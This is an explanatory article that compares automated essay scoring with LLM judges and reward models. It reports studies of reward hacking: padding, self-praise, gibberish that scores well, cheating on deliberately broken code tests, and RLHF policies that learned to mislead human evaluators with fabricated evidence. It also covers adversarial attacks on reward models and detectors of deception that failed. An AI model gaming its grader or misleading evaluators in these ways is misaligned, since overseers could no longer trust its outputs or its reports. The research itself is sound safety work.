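When a language model replaces e-rater as the grader, the writer and the judge may be the same model. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, GPT-4.1 wrote 20 Estonian exam essays and then graded them. It gave 19 the full 27 points and took one point off the other for spelling. A strict version of the same grader had given real students an average of 18.2. The model may well have written better essays than most students, but no human graded its essays, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference is favoritism.

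Other experiments have tried to separate favoritism from quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. Every judge favored its own answers. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did.

Some of the earlier evidence that judges prefer their own answers is weaker than it looked. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the experiments of four well-known papers and attributed an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference to uncertainty. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is better will often choose wrongly, and sometimes the wrong choice will be its own answer by chance. Half of the results were no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for this.

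Style also seems to affect self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had picked from a common list, so there was no prose to recognize. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made the selection. But labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

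A larger problem may be that language models prefer text written by other language models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for people. A model's preference for a text was only 1.9 percentage points higher when it had written the text itself, and the confidence interval, from −0.8 to 4.6, includes zero. Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question, but the data are public. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

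Self-preference also varies by model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when judges graded against health rubrics, Google's Gemma models tended to overrate other Gemma models, while Meta's Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves or other Llama models. A developer can avoid self-preference by using a judge from another company, but this does not help against a preference that most models share.

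This preference may extend to nonsense. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (The Star, 2026) reports that the researcher Christoph Heilig found that OpenAI's GPT models consistently gave higher ratings to "pseudo-literary" nonsense, even with reasoning turned on. E-rater also gave high scores to BABEL's nonsense, but a modern language model can usually tell that a sentence makes no sense.

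### Training a model to write

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained creative-writing models at Alibaba, mostly on Chinese text. They first used an ordinary single-score reward model, fitted to about 200,000 human preferences. The trained writing model gave long answers and added passages at the end explaining how well it had met the user's request, even when it hadn't.

They then tried a pairwise reward. For each request, the policy writes a group of answers, and the training program picks one at random as a reference. An AI judge compares every answer with the reference. It writes principles for that request, then a critique, then a score from 0 to 10 for each of the two answers. An answer that beats the reference earns +1, and any other earns −1. The margin doesn't affect the reward, so an answer gains nothing extra from an absurdly high score. If nearly all the answers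 in a group win or nearly all lose, the program skips that request, because the reference was probably unusual.

| | Single-score reward | Pairwise reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of self-justification | 417 | 58 |
| Score on WritingBench, a public benchmark | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Score on Alibaba's own writing test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Reward's accuracy on human preferences in creative writing | 64.7% | 57.5% |

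Self-justification accounts for 359 of the 580 units of extra length, or about 62 percent. The less accurate reward produced the model that wrote better, at least on Alibaba's test. Again, accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers does little to predict how reliable the reward stays once a policy is trained on it.

The policy trained with the single-score reward got the highest WritingBench score of any model in the comparison, even though some of its answers had turned into largely unreadable gibberish during training. Its low score on Alibaba's own test better reflected the poor writing. That test also relies on a reward model, although Jia and colleagues report that its scores agree well with human judgments.

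The researchers changed the training algorithm along with the reward, so the comparison does not isolate the reward's effect. Their human evaluation also covered a different pair of models, both trained from a version already fine-tuned for writing. In 166 comparisons, people preferred the model trained with the pairwise reward 28 times and the one trained with the single-score reward 18 times, and saw no difference in the other 120. The difference between 28 and 18 could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the pairwise reward reduces padding is therefore much stronger than the evidence that people prefer the resulting prose.

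Self-praise has appeared again in training with rubrics, where an AI judge checks each answer against a list of criteria. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers that claimed to be correct earned high scores. When the researchers told the judge not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Some of that drop may come from requiring quotations, which makes grading stricter in general.

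Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately induced reward hacking. They added a bonus to an AI judge's score whenever an answer contained self-praise, then trained a small policy on the total. On instruction-following tasks, the policy took 478 training steps to start exploiting this bonus, but only 116 to start exploiting a similar bonus for particular words. Early in training, the favored words were slightly more common in successful answers and self-praise was less common, so ordinary training spread the words before the policy had learned to exploit them. When they trained the policy on medical questions instead, its WritingBench score fell from 4.5 to 3.3 with the self-praise bonus, but only to 4.1 without it.

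Rubric training can look harmful in one field and helpful in another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) had two AI judges compare a policy's answers from before and after training, without showing them the rubric. In medicine, the judges preferred the untrained model in 66 and 94 percent of pairs, but in writing they almost never did. The training may have improved the writing, but the study had no human raters, and AI judges that share a preference for polished prose would probably have chosen the trained model even without a real improvement.

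### From exploiting grading rules to other behavior

A model that learns to exploit a grader may also start to misbehave in other ways, which would be more serious than padding or self-praise in a story. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models to exploit stated grading rules, some of them for writing tasks, and the models then showed other unwanted behavior. Because the researchers taught the exploitation deliberately, the study does not show how often ordinary training on essays or stories would teach a model to game its grader.

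In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) cite this work and a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that undetected reward hacking may lead to broader misalignment, or behavior that conflicts with what developers intend. In their own experiments, they gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with deliberately broken tests, which it could pass only by cheating. They looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that distinguished decisions to cheat from decisions not to. Suppressing the cheating pattern reduced reward hacking on these tasks and on tasks in ordinary language.

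This suggests that cheating on code and gaming a written task have something in common inside the model, which would make it easier for one to lead to the other. It is not evidence that the habit spreads to unrelated harmful behavior. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behavior during reinforcement learning, depending on how developers design the training environment.

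## Repairs to the scorer itself

When developers find that a scorer rewards padding, they can change what the score measures. Testing organizations and AI companies have tried many of the same repairs, and most reduce gaming. It is harder to tell whether a repair removed the fault or only moved it to another feature.

### Limiting or removing a feature

The organization score in e-rater stops rising after three supported main points. This limit works because the feature is a count and the developers could decide how many points were enough.

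A reward model has no separate count to limit. Developers usually subtract a penalty from its score instead:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,L(y)$$

Here $L(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and developers choose $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, every extra 100 tokens must raise the reward by at least one point to be worthwhile. *ODIN* (2024) tested this penalty on Vicuna-7B, a small chatbot model, and found that GPT-4 rated the answers higher at a given length. Capping the reward, the method most similar to e-rater's limit, also helped at some settings, but a tight cap hindered learning.

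ODIN, the paper's own method, gives the reward model two outputs, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length. Their sum has to predict the human choices, and training also minimizes this term:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The term is lowest when the quality output is uncorrelated with length and the length output is perfectly correlated with it. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on $r^Q$ alone. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from .42 to .01, while accuracy on human preferences fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. Eight college students also preferred answers from ODIN's policies to equally long answers from policies trained with a length penalty.

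ODIN's quality output still favored longer answers, however. It matched people's preferences 82.4 percent of the time when they had preferred the longer of two answers, but when they had preferred the shorter one it matched only 45.4 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. People preferred the longer answer in 66 percent of the pairs, so these figures imply that ODIN scored it higher in about 73 percent, compared with 78 percent for the ordinary reward model. The correlation between the quality score and length could still vanish, probably because it is calculated across answers to many prompts, and a long answer to one prompt may be short for another.

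Fein and colleagues remove length from inside a finished reward model. They run it on short and wordy versions of the same correct solutions and take the average difference between its internal activations, the numbers that its last layer passes on to produce the score. Scaled to length 1, this difference gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents wordiness. For a new answer with activations $\mathbf{h}$, they subtract the part that lies along that direction:

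$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

On grade-school mathematics problems, this repair narrowed the accuracy gap between short and long correct solutions, both for the reward model that favored length and for those that penalized it. It also reduced the penalty for hedging. It had much less effect on biases related to agreement with the user and model-specific style, which no single direction captured well.

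Developers can also correct a benchmark without changing the reward. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates how often a model would beat a baseline if their answers were equally long. This stops a model from raising its leaderboard rank by padding its answers, but it doesn't change what the policy learns.

Other repairs do not target a feature chosen in advance. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out about 30 or 50 percent of a rubric's criteria during training, so that a policy can't rely on the same ones throughout. This reduced reward hacking in policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, without measurably hurting performance on the kind of task they trained on. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, argue that corrections for length alone generalize poorly.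 They instead build the reward from a small number of active factors, which should make it less sensitive to accidental patterns in the data.

### Attacking the scorer before use

A developer can also try to fool a scorer before anyone relies on it. Higgins and Heilman (2014) set out to quantify how susceptible automated scorers are to gaming in *Managing What We Can Measure*. Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019) explain the procedure in *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines*, a patent assigned to ETS.

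The tester scores real responses, alters them as a student might, and scores them again. The alterations are familiar tricks, such as repeating the whole response or swapping in rarer synonyms. For $N$ responses $R_1, \dots, R_N$, the susceptibility is

$$\Gamma = \max_{s}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\mathrm{Score}(s(R_i)) - \mathrm{Score}(R_i)\big]$$

where $s$ is one combination of alterations. The formula takes the average gain for each combination and keeps the largest, since a student can use several tricks at once.

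Higgins and colleagues tested three scoring programs, labeled JZ, LT and XC, on ten questions. They repeated each response up to two extra times, added 0, 15 or 30 words from the question, and added one of six amounts of academic vocabulary, for a total of 54 combinations. On four of the ten questions, the best combination raised JZ's average score by more than one point. Repetition alone, with two extra copies, raised JZ's scores by an average of only 0.18 points and affected the other programs less. All three programs gave some credit for words copied from the question.

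If length turns out to raise scores, the patent suggests flagging responses more than four standard deviations longer than average, or giving them a low score or a zero. Because the measure averages over all responses, it can hide a trick that helps weak students and hurts strong ones. It also covers only tricks that the testers thought of.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, had a language model find the tricks. They trained an attacker by reinforcement learning on this reward:

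$$R_{\text{adv}} = r_1 - \lambda r_2 \quad \text{if } r_1 > T$$

Here $r_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack, $r_2$ is the score from a second reward model, and $T$ is the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. If $r_1$ falls below $T$, the attacker gets a large penalty. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the attacker learns to write answers that the first reward model scores well and the second scores very badly.

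The attack worked on three leading reward models. Human annotators confirmed that the higher-scoring answer was the worse one in 100 percent of cases for Skywork-Gemma 27B, 83 percent for Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79 percent for Nemotron 340B. Skywork-Gemma gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, much as the three essay-style scorers credited words copied from the question. Llama-Nemotron accepted gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and Nemotron 340B rewarded text without punctuation. Swapping in synonyms succeeded only 13 to 20 percent of the time, which resembles the small effect that Bejar and colleagues found for e-rater.

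Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to the preference data, pairing each with an ordinary answer marked as better, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward model improved for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking set in, although their best quality rose only slightly. The process took about three times as much computing as standard RLHF. It also misses any error that both reward models make, because the attacker gets no extra reward for an answer that both overrate.

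*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* tested whether this kind of training protects ACTA, the medical short-answer grader, against tricks left out of the training. The table shows how often ACTA accepted responses that imitated each gaming strategy.

| Gaming strategy | Before the repair | Trained on all three strategies | Trained on the other two only |
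|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary of the question | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Correct and incorrect answers mixed together | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

Accuracy on real responses stayed high. Training on two strategies gave ACTA most of the possible protection against summaries and mixed answers, but none against copied words. Adversarial training is therefore well supported in both fields, but it may not protect against new tricks. The ACTA researchers also used the same methods to generate their training and test responses, and a real examinee might do something different.

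### Combining several scorers

If scorers make different mistakes, averaging their scores should dilute each one's errors. When ACTA's researchers combined it with four other medical language models, the share of mixed answers accepted fell from 4.1 to 3.5 percent, a small gain on top of adversarial training.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied ensembles of reward models in more detail. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. From each copy, they then trained five reward models on the same preferences. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary answers, but their scores differed much more on answers from a policy trained against one of them.

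Ensembles of five reward models did better than single ones. In a best-of-n summarization test judged by a larger reward model, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3 percent of the time. Ensembles whose members shared their pretraining reached 87.3 percent, and those with separately pretrained members reached 90 percent.

But all the members of an ensemble could reward the same bad habit. About 8 percent of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, and after RLHF with an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers did. In a summarization task, summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original text. When the reward was for factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid getting them wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates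 are good for text close to what is familiar but too low for text far from it, where all the members may extend the same pattern too far.

Some ensembles lower the score when their members disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a formula that includes this cautious version:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the possible rewards for the answer. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and two equally trusted reward models score an answer 4 and 0. Their average is 2, but the formula gives about 0.7. If both score the answer 4, the formula also gives 4, so it doesn't protect against an error they share.

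Ensembles take a lot of compute, and *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less because the members share most of a network. The results for shared pretraining suggest a drawback, since similar members are more likely to make the same mistakes.

### Retraining on exploited text

Developers can also let the policy find the weaknesses and then correct the reward model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a policy against a proxy reward model, collected expert grades for its latest answers and updated the proxy, repeating this cycle several times. In some versions they used the expert to detect when quality began to fall, while in others they updated the proxy at fixed intervals.

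In one experiment, the language model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, served as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100 but required a very large number of expert grades. The table shows how much of that gain each method that used fewer expert grades achieved.

| Update to the proxy | Share of the gain | Expert grades needed |
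|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | Only enough to decide when to stop |
| New grading rubrics written from expert feedback | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Training on full written feedback, smaller sample | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Training on full written feedback, larger sample | 100% | 3 times fewer |

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy on the expert's numerical scores alone, using as much data as in the last row. After every update, the policy started to overoptimize within 200 steps. So retraining worked much better when the proxy also learned the reasons for a grade, which ordinary reward models and e-rater don't learn.

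The timing of a repair also matters, because the researchers found it difficult to undo overoptimization once it had happened. They ran each method only once or twice. Human experts would also probably be less consistent than a language model.

In essay scoring, the equivalent would be to have people regrade essays by coached or AI-assisted students and refit the scorer to the new grades. The readers in the ETS study by Zhong and colleagues have already graded a suitable set of AI-written essays. But refitting e-rater would change only the weights on its ten features. If a fluent but empty essay has the same feature values as a fluent essay with a good argument, e-rater will give both the same score whatever the weights are. A neural network can learn new features from the corrected examples, so this repair probably works better for reward models than for e-rater.

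### Coarser scores

Reward models can give a fraction of a point for one more impressive word, which a reader grading on a six-point scale can't do. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a weakness. In one example, a Skywork reward model scored answers to a question asking for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. It gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both are correct. It gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer, −18.8, slightly more than Farah.

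A policy can learn from such differences even when they have nothing to do with quality. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore measure two properties of a reward model. Discriminative ability is how often it scores the better of two unequal answers higher, and specificity is how often it gives equally good answers nearly the same score. The usual benchmarks mostly measure discriminative ability.

Their repair gives the same reward to answers whose scores are too close to distinguish. The reward model scores each answer four times while randomly switching off 2 percent of its internal units (Monte Carlo dropout), and the spread of the four scores indicates how noisy they are. If two answers probably differ by less than a chosen amount, they go into the same group, and every answer in a group gets the same whole-number reward. The repair made training about 15 percent slower.

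To test the method, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on data in which 80 percent of the pairs rewarded following instructions and 20 percent rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more and more. With grouped scores, it hedged a little but kept following instructions. They also compared raw and grouped scores from four existing reward models. Grouping gave better results in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no significant difference in the other 14. All the policies started from the same Llama model.

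Viswanathan and colleagues draw new boundaries for each set of answers, so that small differences within a group disappear. A fixed essay scale doesn't offer the same protection. Suppose padding adds 0.1 to an essay's unrounded score, and the program then rounds to a whole number. If the unrounded scores are evenly spread, 10 percent of the padded essays gain a full point and the others gain nothing, so the average gain is still 0.1. The e-rater experiments didn't test this prediction, since none of them compared a coarse scale with a fine one.

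Neither method stops a large error. BABEL's nonsense earned top marks on a six-point scale. Eisenstein and colleagues warned in 2023 that Monte Carlo dropout, like ensembles, might underestimate uncertainty on very unfamiliar text. If so, grouping would not correct a high score for gibberish.

### When a repair moves the problem

Lamparth and colleagues raise the most serious objection to repairs that target a single feature. Length, confidence and flattery tend to vary together, so removing the reward for one can shift optimization pressure to another, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

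They demonstrated it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B with a length penalty:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

Here $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the original reward and $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each setting. At $\lambda = 8$, every extra 100 tokens lowered the reward by eight points.

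| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the policy stated | .80 | .84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers | .72 | .65 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

In the third row, 1 would be perfect and .5 would mean that confidence did not predict correctness. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. One likely reason is that hedging adds words, so a length penalty also penalizes hedging.

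The experiment does not show that overconfidence caused the wrong answers. The penalty may have caused them directly, because shorter answers gave the policy less room to reach the right answer. Either way, a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the repair worked.

A test on ordinary text would also have missed the problem. Such a test examines the reward model alone, but the result of training depends on the policy as well. For example, take an imaginary reward model that gives $w_L$ points per unit of length and $w_C$ points per unit of confidence. Suppose both features follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 in the starting policy's answers, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 1. The best policy under the RLHF objective then raises average confidence by

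$$\Delta_C = w_C + \rho\, w_L$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting policy's answers. Let both weights be 1 at first, and let the developer then remove length by setting $w_L$ to 0.

| Starting policy | Rise in confidence before the repair | Rise in confidence after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are less confident ($\rho = -.5$) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
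| Length and confidence are unrelated ($\rho = 0$) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the first policy, rewarding length had held confidence down, and removing that reward doubles the rise in confidence. In the second, the repair has no effect on confidence. A test on a fixed set of texts shows the same result in both cases, with length no longer affecting the score and confidence counting as much as before. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test is not enough to predict a repair's effect. With one reward model, one repair and one set of test texts, they construct four starting policies for which the outcomes range from clear success to a loss of quality. The test results are identical for all four, so even knowing the true quality of every test text would not help predict the outcome.

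They also found signs of the problem in a published repair that adjusts reward for length after the reward model has scored the answers. When all prompts were pooled, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from .316 to .037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four newer reward models scored longer answers lower after the repair, and for three the relation between length and reward was stronger than before.

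Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it or overcorrecting. In five cases, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others were reported to improve quality from optimized policies, but were not checked for changes in other features. The remaining 13 were not tested for a change in quality after optimization. Several of the repairs may still have worked well despite the missing evidence.

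To check whether a repair has only shifted the gaming to another feature, Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing at least two different starting policies against the repaired reward model, using best-of-n sampling or a short training run. Developers should then measure the policies' length, confidence and sycophancy as well as their correctness. This takes more work than running a benchmark, and the policies could still be exploiting a feature that nobody measured.

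None of the essay-scoring studies described here measured whether students make the same kind of shift. They might, since a coach who learned that e-rater stops counting main points at three could tell students to write three long points instead of six short ones. The ACTA experiment didn't test this, because its researchers wrote the gaming responses in advance and no examinee adapted to the repaired grader. A proper test would compare essays written before and after a known change to a scorer, using new human grades and measurements of the features whose scoring didn't change. ETS has revised e-rater several times, so it may already have suitable essays.

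## Human readers, flags, secrecy and other safeguards around the scorer

A testing organization can also limit how much depends on a flawed scorer instead of fixing it. For years, ETS took GRE essay scores only from human readers and used e-rater as a check on them.

### A second human reader

*Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes how ETS used e-rater to check human scores. One person read each essay, and ETS compared that person's score with e-rater's. If the two were close, the human score stood. If not, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores, with a further reading if those differed by more than a point. For example, if e-rater gave a BABEL essay a 6 and the first reader gave it a 1, a second person would read it and e-rater's 6 would not count toward the final score.

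ETS researchers Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman later argued, in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (2017), for combining human and machine scores so that the machine's score would count. *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, a guide from the test-preparation company PrepScholar, describes a rule of this kind, in which ETS averages the two scores if they "closely agree" and otherwise uses two human scores. ETS's own *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) and *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* both mention a score from e-rater but give no rule for combining it with a human one.

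The choice of rule matters when gaming is mild. If a reader gives an essay a 4 and e-rater gives it 4.6, the older rule produces a 4, while averaging produces 4.3 before rounding. Averaging therefore adds half of any inflation to the score when the inflation is too small to trigger a second reader.

ETS relies on people even less on the TOEFL, its English test for non-native speakers. In 2013, e-rater and human readers both contributed to TOEFL essay scores, and an ETS article, *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013), argued that automated scoring was not yet mature enough to provide the only score on a high-stakes test. But in the version introduced in January 2026, an AI scoring engine grades the writing tasks, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025). People take over when the engine's confidence is low, and they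 regularly review a random sample of responses, according to the *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, 2025).

Cost is an obvious reason to use fewer readers. By Zhang's count, more than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012 and wrote over 1.3 million essays. But a gamed response may not lower the engine's confidence, and then only the random review can catch it. If 2 percent of students used some trick, reviewers reading 100 random responses would see two cases on average and have a 13 percent chance of seeing none.

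The counterpart in training is a human spot check. A policy is easier to check than a population of students because all the answers come from one model, and a habit it has learned tends to show up in many of them. In some of their experiments, Ye and Benton had the expert grade 100 new answers after every 50 training steps, and they updated the proxy reward model if the expert's scores had fallen by a standard deviation or more. The expert's grades for a single story varied by 4 or 5 points out of 100 from one grading to the next, but averaging 100 grades reduces that noise to about half a point.

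Ye and Benton's expert was a language model, so it could grade cheaply. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people $1.50 to $3 for a three-minute decision about a reading question and $1 to $9 for a ten-minute decision about a program. At $3 each, checking 100 answers costs $300. Ye and Benton needed on the order of 100,000 grades to train directly on the expert's scores. At $3 and three minutes each, that many human grades would cost $300,000 and take 5,000 hours. A 1,000-word story takes longer than three minutes to judge well, so the cost would be higher. Developers can afford spot checks, but having people read every answer is impractical.

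### When human readers are fooled

Spot checks also depend on people recognizing a bad answer. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes this harder, using 7-billion-parameter language models on two kinds of task.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. No evaluator knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

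The researchers trained the reading model on two rewards. One reward model imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments for this task, and the other learned from the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too little human data to fit a reward model for programming, so they gave the reward to any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the testing done by the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

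| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers that people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Rise in wrong answers that people accepted | 24.1 points | 23.5 points | 18.3 points |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. After training on the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. The reading model had learned to pick out favorable evidence or make it up, and to argue consistently for a false conclusion. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

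The time limit probably made the evaluators easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so an evaluator with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Researchers who later reviewed the study's code argued on the forum LessWrong that bugs in the training setup had caused much of the effect, and they did not find it again after correcting one of the experiments. The 2026 experiment *More Convincing, Not More Correct* is better evidence that wrong answers can become more persuasive during training, but its judges were language models.

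Zhang acknowledges that sophisticated words and memorized text may sway human readers as well as machines. According to Samant and colleagues, raters at Pearson often give the student the benefit of the doubt when they first see a memorized passage, and recognize it only after seeing nearly the same words in several essays. A program that compares thousands of essays has an advantage in detecting such repetition, even if it doesn't understand the text.

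### Advisory flags and detectors

An advisory flag is a warning from a separate check that a text is unusual and its automatic score should not be trusted. ETS has used these flags with e-rater for more than a decade. According to Perelman, they cover repeated text, off-topic essays, copying from the question, extreme lengths and structures the program can't analyze. In 2018, the ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor reported a flag for nonsense essays generated by BABEL.

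Perelman accepts that ETS can probably detect BABEL essays now, but argues that the flag is of little use, since students can't use the generator in an exam and those who imitated its methods would almost certainly pass the check. Perelman also objects that e-rater still gave the flagged essays moderate to high scores. Those scores matter little when a flag sends the essay to a person, but they show that ETS had not repaired the scorer, so nonsense that escapes the flag can keep its high score.

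Students do memorize the templates that Pearson's flag targets, which are essays with blanks for the topic. They use templates because Pearson's English test draws on a large pool of questions, which makes it impractical to memorize an essay for each one. One template, easy to find online, begins by describing "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a blank.

Samant and colleagues built a detector that compares each response with known templates and with the question, then measures how much of the text matches neither. They trained it on 213 responses and tested it on 106 others. It flagged 32 of the 55 test responses that human raters had labeled as heavily templated and none of the other 51. Because the sample is small, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6 percent.

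*Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) reports a larger check, in which two raters and Pearson's detector each judged 2,000 essays. The raters agreed on 1,530, and among these the detector flagged 16 that neither rater had. On review, Pearson found template text in all 16 and concluded that the detector had been right. That may be true, but reviewers who know what the detector decided are not an independent check, and the count of 16 leaves out the 470 essays on which the raters disagreed. Since 2024, Pearson has also had people score the content of two speaking tasks, and they can see the detector's findings as they score.

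After each new release, the share of responses the detector flagged jumped, then declined over the following months as online forums reported that the "algorithm had changed" and students moved to other templates. Pearson responded by searching for new templates and updating its list. The flag also improved some of the coaching. Samant and colleagues noticed online advice that told students to address the question and write correct English.

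In training, developers can use a detector of unusual outputs, or treat disagreement among several reward models as a warning. False alarms do less harm here than in an exam, where a student who wrongly gets a zero may lose a university place. Leaving a good answer out of a training batch hurts nobody, so developers can set a detector to be much more sensitive than Pearson's.

But a detector built from artificial examples may miss what a policy learns by itself. Wen and colleagues tried a method that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared, but it did no better than chance on the programs from Wen and colleagues' own RLHF experiment. Perelman's objection to the BABEL flag is similar. He argues that detecting the researchers' example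 doesn't show that a detector would catch real cases.

Reward model uncertainty has the weakness already described for ensembles, whose members can make the same mistake. Any warning also becomes less useful once it affects the reward, because training then rewards the policy for avoiding the detector. The policy can learn to do this within a single training run, without advice having to spread online.

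### Keeping the features secret

Testing organizations can hide how a scorer works. In 2012, a Pearson executive refused to let Perelman test the company's essay scorer because Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work". ETS was more open about e-rater, and that openness helped BABEL's creators.

Secrecy doesn't prevent coaching, but it makes coaching less accurate. Hughes and Clesham report that coaches with mistaken ideas about Pearson's scorer have told students to imitate a British accent, speak like a robot or repeat only part of a sentence. Such advice may not raise anyone's score, and some of it could lower scores, but it still affects how students prepare.

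Secrecy also makes a scorer harder to evaluate. Zhang argues that outsiders can judge a scoring system's usefulness and risks only if its procedures are open, and counts reasonable transparency among the conditions for using automated scores alone on high-stakes tests. In its technical manual for the new TOEFL, ETS gives examples of features for the email task, including hedge words and modal verbs such as "could" as signs of politeness. A coach who reads this can tell students to add a few of these words, although the manual doesn't give the weights.

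Testing organizations have a better case for hiding how they detect gaming. Samant and colleagues do not explain how Pearson discovers new templates, and they removed the dates and percentages from their graph of detection rates. Publishing the list of known templates would mostly help people avoid using them.

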